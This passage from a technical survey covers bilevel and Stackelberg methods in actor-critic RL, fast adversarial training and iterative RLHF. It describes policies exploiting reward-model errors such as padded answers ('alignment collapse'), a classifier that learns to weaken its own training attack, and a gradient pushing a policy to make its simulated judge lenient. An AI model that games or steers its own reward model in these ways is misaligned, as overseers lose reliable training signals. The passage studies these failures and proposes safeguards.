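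Training worked better with the actor as leader than with the critic as leader in every comparison. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the two objectives. The critic's squared error has a well-defined minimum that a leader can anticipate, while the actor's objective is often close to linear, and a linear function has no interior maximum. In the one-step problem, the actor's best response is 1 when the critic's $w$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The second derivative of $w\theta$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero everywhere, so a leading critic could not compute its total derivative without damping.

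They explain SAC's smaller gains similarly. The entropy bonus gives the actor's objective some curvature, which already removes much of the cycling that anticipation would otherwise prevent.

All these comparisons measure return, the reward that the actor collected in the simulator. A higher return is progress on the true objective, but it does not show how much the actor exploited its critic. An anticipating actor could collect more reward and still leave the critic's estimates more inflated than before. Measuring exploitation would require comparing the critic's estimates with the returns, as Fujimoto and colleagues did for ordinary actor-critic training.

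The source of the labels matters for this. In the on-policy experiments, the critic learned from returns the actor had collected, so apart from noise the actor could raise the labels only by earning more reward. In the DDPG and SAC versions, the steering term generally favours next actions that the target network rates highly, whether or not those ratings are too high, because such actions raise the labels and then the critic's estimates.

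### The gap between actor-critic and the true gradient

The critic in the one-step problem predicted the reward exactly, but the actor still got only half the gradient. In more ordinary settings the critic is also inaccurate, which introduces bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, describes this bias as a tradeoff that actor-critic methods make for less noisy updates. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) identifies exactly what an actor loses by relying on a critic.

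Their central quantity is the critic's residual, $\delta(s,a)$: the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, plus the critic's discounted estimate for what follows, minus its estimate for $(s,a)$ itself. A perfect critic has a residual of zero everywhere. They show that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\theta) - J(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\delta(s,a)\right],$$

where $J_{\text{true}}$ is the expected return scaled by $1 - \gamma$, $J$ is the critic's estimate of it from the starting states, and the average runs over the states and actions that the actor visits. The true gradient is therefore the myopic gradient of $J$ plus the gradient of the average residual. In the one-step problem the residual is $-\theta^2/5 - w\theta$, and its slope at the fitted critic is $-\theta/5$, the missing half.

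A change in the actor affects the average residual in two ways. It changes the actor's next action, which alters the estimate inside the residual, and it changes which states the actor visits, where the residual may be larger or smaller. Most practical algorithms already account for the change in next actions. They take the formula for the true policy gradient, which weights each state by how often the actor visits it, and replace the true returns with the critic's estimates. Wen and colleagues prove that this update omits only the change in which states the actor visits.

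The omission matters directly for exploitation. A negative residual means that the critic rates an action higher than the reward and its own later estimate justify. The missing part of the gradient, which an ordinary actor does not receive, would move the actor away from such actions and toward those the critic underrates.

The gap can be large. Wen and colleagues trained actors in a grid of four connected rooms, with a reward for reaching one cell, and gave the program the exact rewards and movement rules. An actor that followed the true gradient quickly reached optimal performance. Actors that relied on a critic took far longer, even when the critic's loss was very small.

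### When the Stackelberg gradient is exact

Wen and colleagues also prove that the total derivative equals the true policy gradient when the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, its loss weights these pairs by how often the current actor visits them, and every pair has a positive probability. The result also holds for the usual critic update, which treats the bootstrapped label as a constant.

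Their derivation does not require the critic to have converged. With a tabular critic, the factor $[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L]^{-1} \nabla_\phi J$ in the steering term is the same constant for every entry, whatever the actor does, so the critic's current errors cancel exactly. In the one-step problem, this factor is $1/(2\theta)$, which varies with the actor's choice, so an error in $w$ affects the gradient.

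Practical implementations estimate the steering term from a batch of experience because the exact probabilities are unknown. The batch is a fixed list of states and actions, so its derivative with respect to the actor's parameters is zero, even though a different actor would have produced a different list. The sampled version therefore includes the change in next actions but omits the change in which states the actor visits. Without damping, this omission reduces it to the common update, which also leaves out that change.

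Damping may make this worse. The curvature of a table entry is proportional to its share of the actor's visits. These shares add up to 1 over the whole table, so most are probably far below the damping constant of 0.5 that Wen and colleagues used, and damping would then remove nearly all of the steering term. In the four-room task with sampled experience, the Stackelberg actor did about as well as the plain myopic gradient of $J$, and the common actor-critic update finished higher than both.

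Their own remedy, the residual critic, needs no second derivatives. This additional critic learns to predict the discounted sum of future residuals, with $\delta$ as its reward. The true return equals the first critic's estimate plus that sum, so adding the two critics' estimates corrects the first critic's errors. In the four-room task, the combined estimate tracked the true return more closely than the first critic's alone. The corrected actor had the best results, averaged over three runs. The common update eventually reached a similar return but needed over 150,000 more environment steps.

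Wen and colleagues added the same two corrections to SAC and tested them on three continuous control tasks, with five runs each. The residual critic learned faster than SAC on all three, even when SAC made ten critic updates per actor update, and ended higher on one, a robot arm that reaches for a target. The Stackelberg version was about equal to SAC, consistent with the small gains Zheng and colleagues found there. Training with the residual critic was very unstable unless Wen and colleagues limited the size of the residuals, and they set a different limit for each task.

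The two papers' results are fairly consistent. The steering term helps an actor whose myopic gradient leaves out how its own behaviour changes the critic's labels, but it helps much less when the base algorithm already compensates for this. Wen and colleagues tested predicting the critic's errors against predicting its reaction, and predicting the errors worked better.

### Bilevel policy optimisation

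Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, argue that the earlier Stackelberg methods disappointed because their numerical computation was unstable. Conjugate gradient can fail badly when some curvatures are thousands of times larger than others, as they are in neural networks. They replace it with the Nyström method, which approximates the Hessian from a few of its columns (five in their experiments). This allowed a damping constant of 50, a tenth of what Zheng and colleagues needed on continuous tasks.

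BLPO extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the actor. The critic takes three steps on the continuous tasks or ten on the discrete ones, and then the actor takes one step along the total derivative. As a safeguard, the program also caps the size of the correction relative to the myopic gradient.

Prakash and colleagues compared BLPO with PPO over 15 runs per task. BLPO did better on most tasks and equally well on the rest. Its final policy was significantly better on Walker2d and Hopper, and it needed fewer samples to learn two pendulum tasks. On easier problems, PPO was already close to the best possible score. BLPO took noticeably longer to run on simple tasks, but the difference narrowed on complex ones, where the simulator takes up most of the running time.

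On some tasks, neither extra critic steps without the steering term nor a faster critic learning rate was enough to match BLPO. These results are better evidence for the steering term than a comparison with PPO alone, since BLPO also trains its critic more than PPO does. BLPO also did as well as or better than the conjugate-gradient variant on every task, but this comparison is weaker because the listed settings give that variant no damping, so it does not show how a damped version would have done.

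The reason for the gains is also less clear than the gains themselves. The myopic part of BLPO's update is the common actor-critic gradient. By the analysis of Wen and colleagues, this part alone would be the true policy gradient if the critic were perfect, and would need no correction. The steering term would still add the gradient of the average value of the states the actor visits, which also favours higher returns but partly repeats the first term. Some of BLPO's advantage may therefore come from a larger or differently weighted step rather than from anticipating the critic's response.

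The derivation of the steering term holds the set of visited states fixed, so BLPO also leaves out the change in which states the actor visits. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge a further bias from reusing the same experience in two places where the formula requires independent samples.

Prakash and colleagues prove that the method converges in polynomial time, with high probability, to a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof assumes a critic that is linear in its parameters, with features varied enough to make its loss strongly convex, but the experiments used neural network critics with two hidden layers. Like Zheng and colleagues, they report returns but do not measure how much the critic overestimates them.

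### Other leaders and followers

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same mathematics to two parts of the judge. The leader is the network that estimates values. The follower, which has a faster learning rate, is the network that turns raw observations into useful features. The leader treats the follower's latest features as fixed, so the method drops the steering term and relies only on the follower's faster learning to keep it close to a best response.

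In other methods, the follower is another policy, and the critic only helps estimate the gradients. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trains one policy to design a robot's body and another to control it, with the designer as leader. The simulator is again not differentiable, so the paper estimates the mixed second derivative from sampled experience, much as Zheng and colleagues do. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a leader that cannot control how the follower learns but can observe the resulting policy and value estimates.

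*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives by training two follower policies side by side, each approximating the best response to a slightly different objective. The critic learns faster than either policy. Applications include fine-tuning language models.

Like the one-step problem, these methods are sensitive to critic errors. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees of a critic's accuracy do not bound the errors that matter for predicting a follower's response. The prediction depends on differences between the critic's errors, which can be large relative to the change being measured even when each error is small.

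## Errors in the predicted reaction of the judge

For a large judge, a program can only approximate the inverse Hessian in the steering term, so the policy anticipates only an approximate reaction.

### Cheaper substitutes for the inverse Hessian

The exact formula multiplies the slope of the policy's objective along a direction in the judge's parameter space by $1/h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the judge's loss in that direction. Each substitute for the formula replaces $1/h$ with a different factor.

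The crudest approximation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix times a step size $\eta$. It needs no Hessian and amounts to predicting a single gradient step by the judge, as LOLA does for an opponent. It overestimates the reaction where the curvature $h$ is above $1/\eta$ and underestimates it where $h$ is below.

Unrolling $K$ steps of size $\eta$ gives the factor

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^K}{h}$$

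if the judge starts at its best response and its curvature stays constant. With small steps this is always less than $1/h$, and in flat directions it is far less. The Neumann series, which writes the inverse as the infinite sum $\eta \sum_k (I - \eta H)^k$ and keeps the first $K$ terms, gives the same factor. It uses the Hessian $H$ only at the judge's current parameters, so its memory use does not grow with $K$. Unrolling has to store every step, but it also captures how the curvature changes along the way. Both blow up if $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$ in any direction.

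Conjugate gradient computes its own step sizes. Zheng and colleagues used ten iterations but note that five are often enough. Heavy damping probably helps because it evens out the curvatures. If conjugate gradient stops early, the error depends on the starting slope and can have either sign.

The Nyström method needs about one Hessian-vector product for each Hessian column it uses. Its approximation has zero curvature in any direction those columns miss, so with damping $\lambda$ the approximate inverse scales that direction by $1/\lambda$, which is far too large if the true curvature is high.

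The table shows the share of the exact reaction that each method predicts for a judge with four parameters, a diagonal Hessian and very uneven curvatures, so 1 is correct. The conjugate gradient results assume that the policy's objective has the same slope in all four directions.

| Method | $h = 10$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, $\eta = 0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
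| Unrolling or Neumann, 10 steps of 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exact inverse with damping of 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Conjugate gradient, 2 iterations | 0.82 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Nyström, sharpest column, damping of 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Nyström, flattest column, damping of 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Every method in the table misses most of the reaction in the flattest direction. Conjugate gradient would solve this example exactly in four iterations, but a real network has far more distinct curvatures.

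### What damping does to the forecast

Increasing the damping $\lambda$ moves the update from the total derivative toward the myopic gradient. In a direction where the judge's loss has curvature $h$, damping keeps a fraction $h/(h + \lambda)$ of the predicted reaction, so the reaction shrinks fastest in flat directions. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the judge in the table keeps half of its predicted reaction in the flattest direction and nearly all of it in the others.

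Zheng and colleagues interpret damping as computing the leader's update as if the follower had an extra penalty on large parameters, which the real follower lacks. A penalty on moving away from the current parameters has the same second derivative and fits the formula better, since it leaves a fully trained judge at its optimum. Under this interpretation, damping makes the leader predict a smaller change in the judge.

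A judge that gets only a few training steps reacts much as the damped forecast predicts. In flat directions, $K$ steps of size $\eta$ produce about the same reaction as damping of $1/(\eta K)$, which is why two rows of the table nearly agree. The damping of 500 that Zheng and colleagues used on simulated robots corresponds to two plain gradient steps of size 0.001. If the judge takes only two such steps before the policy's next update, the damped forecast predicts its reaction better than the exact inverse does. But it is of little use for predicting where the judge will be after a hundred rounds.

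Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied the damping in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*. Their players are two competing robot policies, so neither is a judge. In a fencing game, they trained attackers with damping of 50, 500 and 1,000, with either the attacker or the defender as leader, and also without lookahead. They used ten random seeds per setting and tested each attacker in 100 bouts against a scripted defender. The two best attackers came from runs in which the attacker led, with damping of 500 and 50. But most attackers in every setting settled on cautious play, so the experiment does not show a clear trend.

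More surprisingly, their hopping robot, trained as leader against an adversary that pushed its foot, scored 5,114 on average, compared with 1,602 without lookahead, even though the damping was 5,000. Giving the adversary ten times as many updates instead of using lookahead raised the score only from 474 to 522, but this was with a different base algorithm, so the results are hard to compare. Still, it seems that even a forecast heavily shrunken by damping can help.

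### Short horizons

A policy that simulates only a few steps of the judge's training optimises against a judge that has barely reacted. Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers by one point, and its loss has curvature 0.1 in the direction that corrects this. Full retraining would remove the error. After ten simulated gradient steps of size 0.1, the error is still 0.9 points, so the policy's incentive to pad is almost as strong as under myopic training. After a hundred steps, the error is still 0.37 points.

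Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied the same problem in programs that tune a network's learning rate by simulating a stretch of training and minimising the loss at the end of it. When gradients are noisy, a small learning rate lowers the loss quickly because it reduces fluctuations in the sharp directions, but the network then makes little progress in the flat ones. Short simulations are therefore biased towards learning rates that are too small. The paper proves that looking one step ahead is optimal for a simple quadratic loss if its curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which neural networks have. In the experiments, a horizon of 100 steps produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

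That work does not involve a judge, so the size of the effect does not carry over. The mechanism probably does, because it depends only on some directions being much slower than others. The published unrolled GANs used at most 20 steps, while a real discriminator trains for many thousands.

### A follower that learns differently

Even a long simulation can mispredict the judge's reaction if it uses the wrong learning rule. Most of the formulas assume the judge takes plain gradient steps, but real judges usually train with Adam. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A small change in the policy rarely flips the sign of a gradient, so it hardly changes that step, whereas a plain-gradient forecast predicts a change proportional to the change in the gradient. Metz and colleagues avoided this mismatch by unrolling Adam.

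The simulated judge can also train on different data from the real one. Metz and colleagues simulated all $K$ discriminator steps on a single batch, although the real discriminator sees a new batch at each step. They found that drawing new batches in the simulation made no significant difference. Labels are a bigger problem for reward models, because simulating their retraining requires guessing ratings that nobody has given yet.

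The follower may also be anticipating the leader. Two LOLA learners each assume that the other takes a plain gradient step, and both are wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call a pair of update rules consistent if each is the best step given the step that the other actually takes. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the players' updates, $L^1$ and $L^2$ for their losses and $\alpha$ for the step size, this means

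$$f_1 = -\alpha \nabla_1 L^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha \nabla_2 L^2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2),$$

where each gradient includes the player's influence on the other's update.

One remedy is higher-order reasoning, in which a second-order learner assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, a third-order learner assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if this sequence converges, its limit is consistent. The sequence can also diverge. On one simple test game with a step size of 0.1, sixth-order reasoning cut their measure of inconsistency from 0.08 to 0.000002, but with a step size of 1, the measure grew from 128 to 131,072. They therefore trained neural networks to output the two updates and penalised any mismatch between the two sides of the equations. This brought the inconsistency to nearly zero at every step size,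 and the players converged over a wider range of step sizes than with LOLA.

They also showed that competitive gradient descent is not consistent in general-sum games. Its first-order version is Zhang and Lesser's method, which has no steering term.

LOLA can push players away from stable solutions of the game. Earlier work blamed this on its wrong assumption about the opponent, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can have the same defect. This kind of inconsistency matters less for a policy and a judge, because an ordinary judge does not anticipate anything. A policy that assumes a naive follower is therefore right on that point, and its errors come from the optimiser, the data and the horizon.

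### A classifier that disarmed its attacker

In all of these cases, the forecast is wrong for reasons the leader does not control. A leader can also cause the errors in its own forecast and benefit from them, and the clearest example comes from image classifiers.

A tiny change to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training defends against this by training on altered images. The classifier leads and lowers its loss, while an attack follows and raises that loss by changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$:

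$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class, $\delta$ the alteration and $\ell$ the loss. Finding the worst alteration exactly is infeasible. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack approximates it with many small steps, which multiplies the training time. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the worst alteration if the loss is linear over that distance.

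The attack uses the classifier's own gradient, so the classifier can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can become so curved near each image that a single gradient no longer points toward a damaging change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) showed that both are global minima of the training objective if the classifier is flexible enough, and related the second to reward hacking.

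They then examined a large ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, trained against a one-step attack with $\varepsilon = 16/256$. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary copy of the network, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary network, so its loss had not simply become flat. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

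| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on a one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Small random step, then one step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8 | 36.3 |

The network looks almost immune to the attack it was trained on, but a small random change to the image before the gradient step removes most of that apparent immunity. An attack computed on a different network, Inception v4, also does more damage than one computed on the trained network itself, which makes sense only if the trained network's own gradients have become misleading. One-step alterations computed on the trained network are also weaker against Inception v4, fooling it 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary network. Training therefore made the attack produce worse images, in addition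 to teaching the network to resist it.

### Sudden collapse, and what prevents it

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived one-step training by starting each attack from a random point. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a classifier trained on the plain one-step attack classified 0.00% of images correctly under a 50-step attack, and one trained with random starts classified 44%. A slightly larger step raised this to 46%, but a step of $2\varepsilon$ reduced it to 0.00%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, because a classifier can lose its robustness within one epoch. Training with random starts took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for multi-step training with the same speed-ups, which reached 51%.

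Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They found that random starts only postpone the collapse, which still occurred at $\varepsilon = 10/255$. A random start helps by making the alteration smaller on average, which keeps the straight-line approximation accurate. Shortening the one-step attack to 7/255 worked about as well (45.4% against 45.6%). Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes disagreement between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point.

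Other remedies act on different parts of the problem:

- Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, which the classifier cannot influence. Against attacks transferred from unseen networks, the worst error rate of Inception v3 fell from 40.8% to about 34%. It remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks that used its own gradients.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to a multi-step attack for a few batches whenever overfitting appears. Training then recovered each time, even without random starts.
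- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the shape of the one-step alteration to the gradient. It takes 1.02 times as long as plain one-step training and, with a noisy start and an added consistency term, reaches 49.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed classifier had learned the exact size of its training attack. It withstood one-step alterations of 6/255 but failed at 2/255, which should be easier to resist. Their method varies the size of each step according to how close to linear the loss appears. They also propose a warning signal that compares two gradients already computed during training. In one run, the signal began to drop about 50 batches before robustness did.

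*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tests more than twenty such methods with the same networks and training schedule, and without extra data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tabulates its results. The best fast methods reach about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, level with multi-step training with weight averaging. But remedies do not always transfer to other datasets. One that scores 50.1% on CIFAR-10 gets 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where multi-step training with weight averaging gets 26.9%.

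Pan also disputes the cause of the collapse. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, multi-step accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse because it barely changes the loss, not because it improves the score.

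A 7.5% change in the loss is hard to reconcile with the doubling of one-step accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run. Pan's label softening may explain part of the gap. It is so heavy that even a perfect classifier has a loss of about 1.44, against 2.30 for random guessing, so the change is larger than it sounds. It is also possible that the first steps into the collapse gain almost nothing and the later ones gain a lot.

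Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever multi-step accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain one-step training, where the average drifts too.

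### How far the comparison goes

In the comparison, the classifier corresponds to the policy and the one-step attack to the simulated judge. In both cases, the leader's training score depends on a forecast of the follower's reaction that takes little compute, and the leader's parameters affect how accurate that forecast is.

A policy has less control over the predicted reaction of its judge than the classifier had over the predicted attack in one-step training. That attack is computed only from the classifier's gradients, while the simulated judge starts from the real judge's parameters, and the policy influences it only through the outputs it trains on. The real judge also retrains after each round, so a gain that existed only in the simulation should show up as a lower score than the simulation predicted. One-step training has no such correction, because it never uses the strong attack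 unless someone adds it as a check.

The comparison understates the risk in another respect. Standard one-step training treats the alteration as a constant when it updates the classifier, so the classifier received no gradient for weakening the attack. Differentiating through the attack would add almost nothing, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, which rarely flip. Training still produced a classifier that weakened the attack. A policy with a steering term does get a gradient through the simulated judge, and that gradient pushes the policy towards any change that makes the simulated reaction more lenient, whether or not the real judge would react the same way.

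To guard against errors in the predicted reaction, a program can simulate the retraining of several judges instead of one, or occasionally run a much longer simulation and compare the two forecasts. It can also record how the judge's scores actually changed after retraining and compare the change with the prediction. The follow-the-ridge program for GANs includes a check of this kind.

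## Language-model policies that anticipate reward-model retraining

In iterative RLHF, the reward model is repeatedly retrained on comparisons of the current policy's answers, so the policy influences its own judge's training data. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one fixed set of comparisons is not enough because the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data as the policy improves. The scores then become least reliable for the answers the policy gives most often.

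### Retraining as a game

The reward model usually predicts a person's choice from the difference between two scores. If $r_\phi(x, y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the set-up of Gauthier and colleagues, the policy writes $y$ and a fixed reference model writes $y'$. The policy's parameters therefore enter the reward model's loss through $y$.

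The STA-RLHF method (Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) treats this loop as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader. This order matches practice if developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, because the reward model then responds to answers the policy has already given. The algorithm nests the reward model's optimisation inside the policy's, but according to Gauthier and colleagues it does not calculate the steering term. Other formulations make the reward model the leader.

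In some Stackelberg methods for language models, a policy anticipates another language model instead of a judge that retrains. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one policy writes an answer and a second policy writes another after seeing the first. The method has no scalar reward model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also uses two language models, and scores their pair of answers by how much five frozen preference models disagree about it. Neither game has a steering term in the sense used here.

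*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) comes closer to ordinary iterative RLHF. It treats the policy as an adversary that finds the reward model's largest error. People then label the result, and the reward model retrains on all the data collected so far. The policy does not look ahead to this retraining, and any protection against exploitation comes from the accumulated labels.

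### The effective reward

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the total derivative so that it applies to individual answers. They start with a simpler reward model, trained to predict the true utility $U(x, y)$ of each answer by minimising half the squared error. Its loss for one answer is $\ell$, and $H$ is the Hessian of its whole loss at the best response $\phi^*$.

Suppose the training data contained slightly more of one answer. The best-fitting parameters would shift, and the shift per unit of added weight is the answer's influence function:

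$$\mathcal{I}(x, y) = -H^{-1} \nabla_\phi \ell(x, y; \phi^*).$$

A change in the policy affects the reward model only by making some answers more likely and others less. The reward model's response is therefore a sum of these influences, each weighted by how much the probability of the answer changed. The policy cares about this response only as far as it changes the average score. Let $\bar g$ be the average, over the policy's answers, of the gradient of the score in the reward model's parameters. Multiplying each influence by $\bar g$ gives the resulting change in the average score, and the leader's whole gradient becomes an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

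$$\tilde r(x, y) = r_{\phi^*}(x, y) + \langle \bar g, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle.$$

The effective reward is the answer's current score plus a bonus for how much training the reward model on that answer would raise the policy's scores in general. With squared errors, the bonus is $(U - r)\,\bar g^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\phi r$, so it grows with the reward model's error on the answer.

To see what the bonus does, suppose a reward model has one parameter, $w$, and scores an answer of length $x$ as $wx$. Short answers have length 1 and a true utility of 1, while padded answers have length 2 and a true utility of 0.8. If the policy writes each kind half the time and the labels are correct, the best fit is $w = 0.52$.

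| Answer | True utility | Score | Bonus | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.00 | 0.52 | +0.29 | 0.81 |
| Padded | 0.80 | 1.04 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

The reward model scores padded answers twice as high as short ones, so a myopic policy pads more. It keeps padding after each retraining because $w$ stays positive, and it ends up writing only padded answers, with $w = 0.4$. The reward model then correctly scores every answer in its training data at 0.8, but it would score a short answer at 0.4. No label ever corrects the score for short answers, because the policy has stopped writing them.

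The effective reward favours short answers instead. A policy that follows it from an even split ends up writing only short ones, with $w = 1$ and a correct score of 1. At that point the reward model would give a padded answer 2, and only the steering term keeps the policy from padding. The starting point also matters because both updates follow slopes. If the policy already pads more than about 61% of its answers, the effective reward favours padding too, and anticipation leads to the same bad result as the myopic update.

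### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call the myopic failure alignment collapse: the policy exploits the reward model's errors, retraining on the resulting answers fails to fix the problem, and the pair settles away from the Stackelberg equilibrium. (They note that other researchers have used the same phrase for a loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning.)

The reward model's score can be written as true utility plus an error. The policy's gradient then splits in the same way, with one part raising utility and the other raising the error. The optimiser receives only their sum, so it cannot separate them.

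Their account of the retraining step is less consistent. In the main argument, retraining on exploitative answers reinforces the errors the policy is exploiting. In the appendix, retraining may correct an overrated answer, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the scores are wrong. If the labels are accurate, the appendix seems closer to the truth, because training on a correctly labelled answer pulls its score towards the label. The errors that persist, as in the padding example, are about answers the policy no longer gives. Retraining would strictly reinforce errors only if the labels were wrong, or if correcting the reward model in one place caused new errors in another.

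### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed fix, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing bonus to the policy's objective with a weight $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the exact bonus, the policy follows the total derivative. But computing the exact bonus requires an inverse Hessian and the true utility of every answer, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate. Gauthier and colleagues therefore simplify the bonus in steps.

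They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, as LOLA does up to a step size. They also replace $\bar g$, the average over all the policy's answers, with the gradient for the one answer under consideration. The bonus then measures only how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. This is a known quantity, the self-influence in TracIn, a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples. Finally, they evaluate everything at the reward model's current parameters and not at its best response. The result, which they call the relaxed form, takes one extra gradient per answer:

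$$-\big(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\|^2.$$

The relaxed bonus always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, because the squared length is never negative. The exact bonus can be positive for an overrated answer if lowering that answer's score also raises the scores of the answers the policy mostly gives. The relaxation leaves out these effects on other answers, which removes most of what the policy could gain by steering its judge and keeps only a correction towards the label.

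The relaxed form still contains $U$. The last simplification removes it. If the reward model took one gradient step of size $\eta$ on an answer, that answer's score would change by about $\eta$ times the relaxed bonus. So the program can compare the scores that two successive versions of the reward model give to the same answer, and use the difference

$$r_{\phi_t}(x, y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x, y)$$

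as the bonus, with the step size absorbed into $\gamma$. The paper calls this the lookahead form, although it looks backwards. The last retraining was on earlier answers, so the difference records how those answers moved the score of the new one. Adding $\gamma$ times the difference to the current score extrapolates the reward model's most recent change. That makes it closer to Zhang and Lesser's method than to LOLA: the policy optimises against a forecast of the judge, and the forecast does not depend on what the policy does next.

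For reward models trained on comparisons, the true utility gives way to the true preference probability. Write $m$ for the difference between the scores of $y$ and $y'$, and $\delta$ for the predicted probability that $y$ wins minus the true one. The relaxed bonus is $-\delta\,\langle \nabla_\phi r(y), \nabla_\phi m \rangle$, and the lookahead form estimates $\delta$ from the last change in $m$:

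$$\hat\delta = -\frac{m_{\phi_t} - m_{\phi_{t-1}}}{\|\nabla_\phi m_{\phi_t}\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero.

| Version | Inverse Hessian | True utility or preference for each candidate | Effects on other answers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | needed | needed | included |
| Relaxed | replaced by the identity | needed | dropped |
| Lookahead | replaced by the identity | estimated from the last retraining | dropped |

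### A reward model that cannot be right

In the simplest experiment, the policy outputs a list $y$ of 50 numbers instead of text. True utility is $U = 10\,e^{-0.3\|y - y^*\|^2}$, which peaks at 10 when $y = y^*$. The target $y^*$ has 2 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The reward model scores $y$ as a weighted sum, $w \cdot y$. Its weights start close to 1 on the first three numbers and small and random on the other 47. A penalty on the size of $y$ stands in for the KL penalty. The policy and the reward model each take one gradient step per round, for 300 rounds.

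The myopic policy increasingly used the 47 useless numbers, reached high scores and lost true utility. The policy with the relaxed correction ended close to the peak.

Gauthier and colleagues prove why the myopic run should fail in a slightly idealised version, where the policy plays its exact best response each round. That response is always proportional to $w$, so the reward model trains on an output that points along its own weight vector, and the correction changes only the length of $w$, not its direction. The policy therefore stays on the line set by the initial random weights. With the experiment's constants and typical starting noise, the best point on that line has a utility of about 6 out of 10, and the process settles beyond it, at about 4. Retraining cannot help because the policy never produces an example that would correct the reward model's error.

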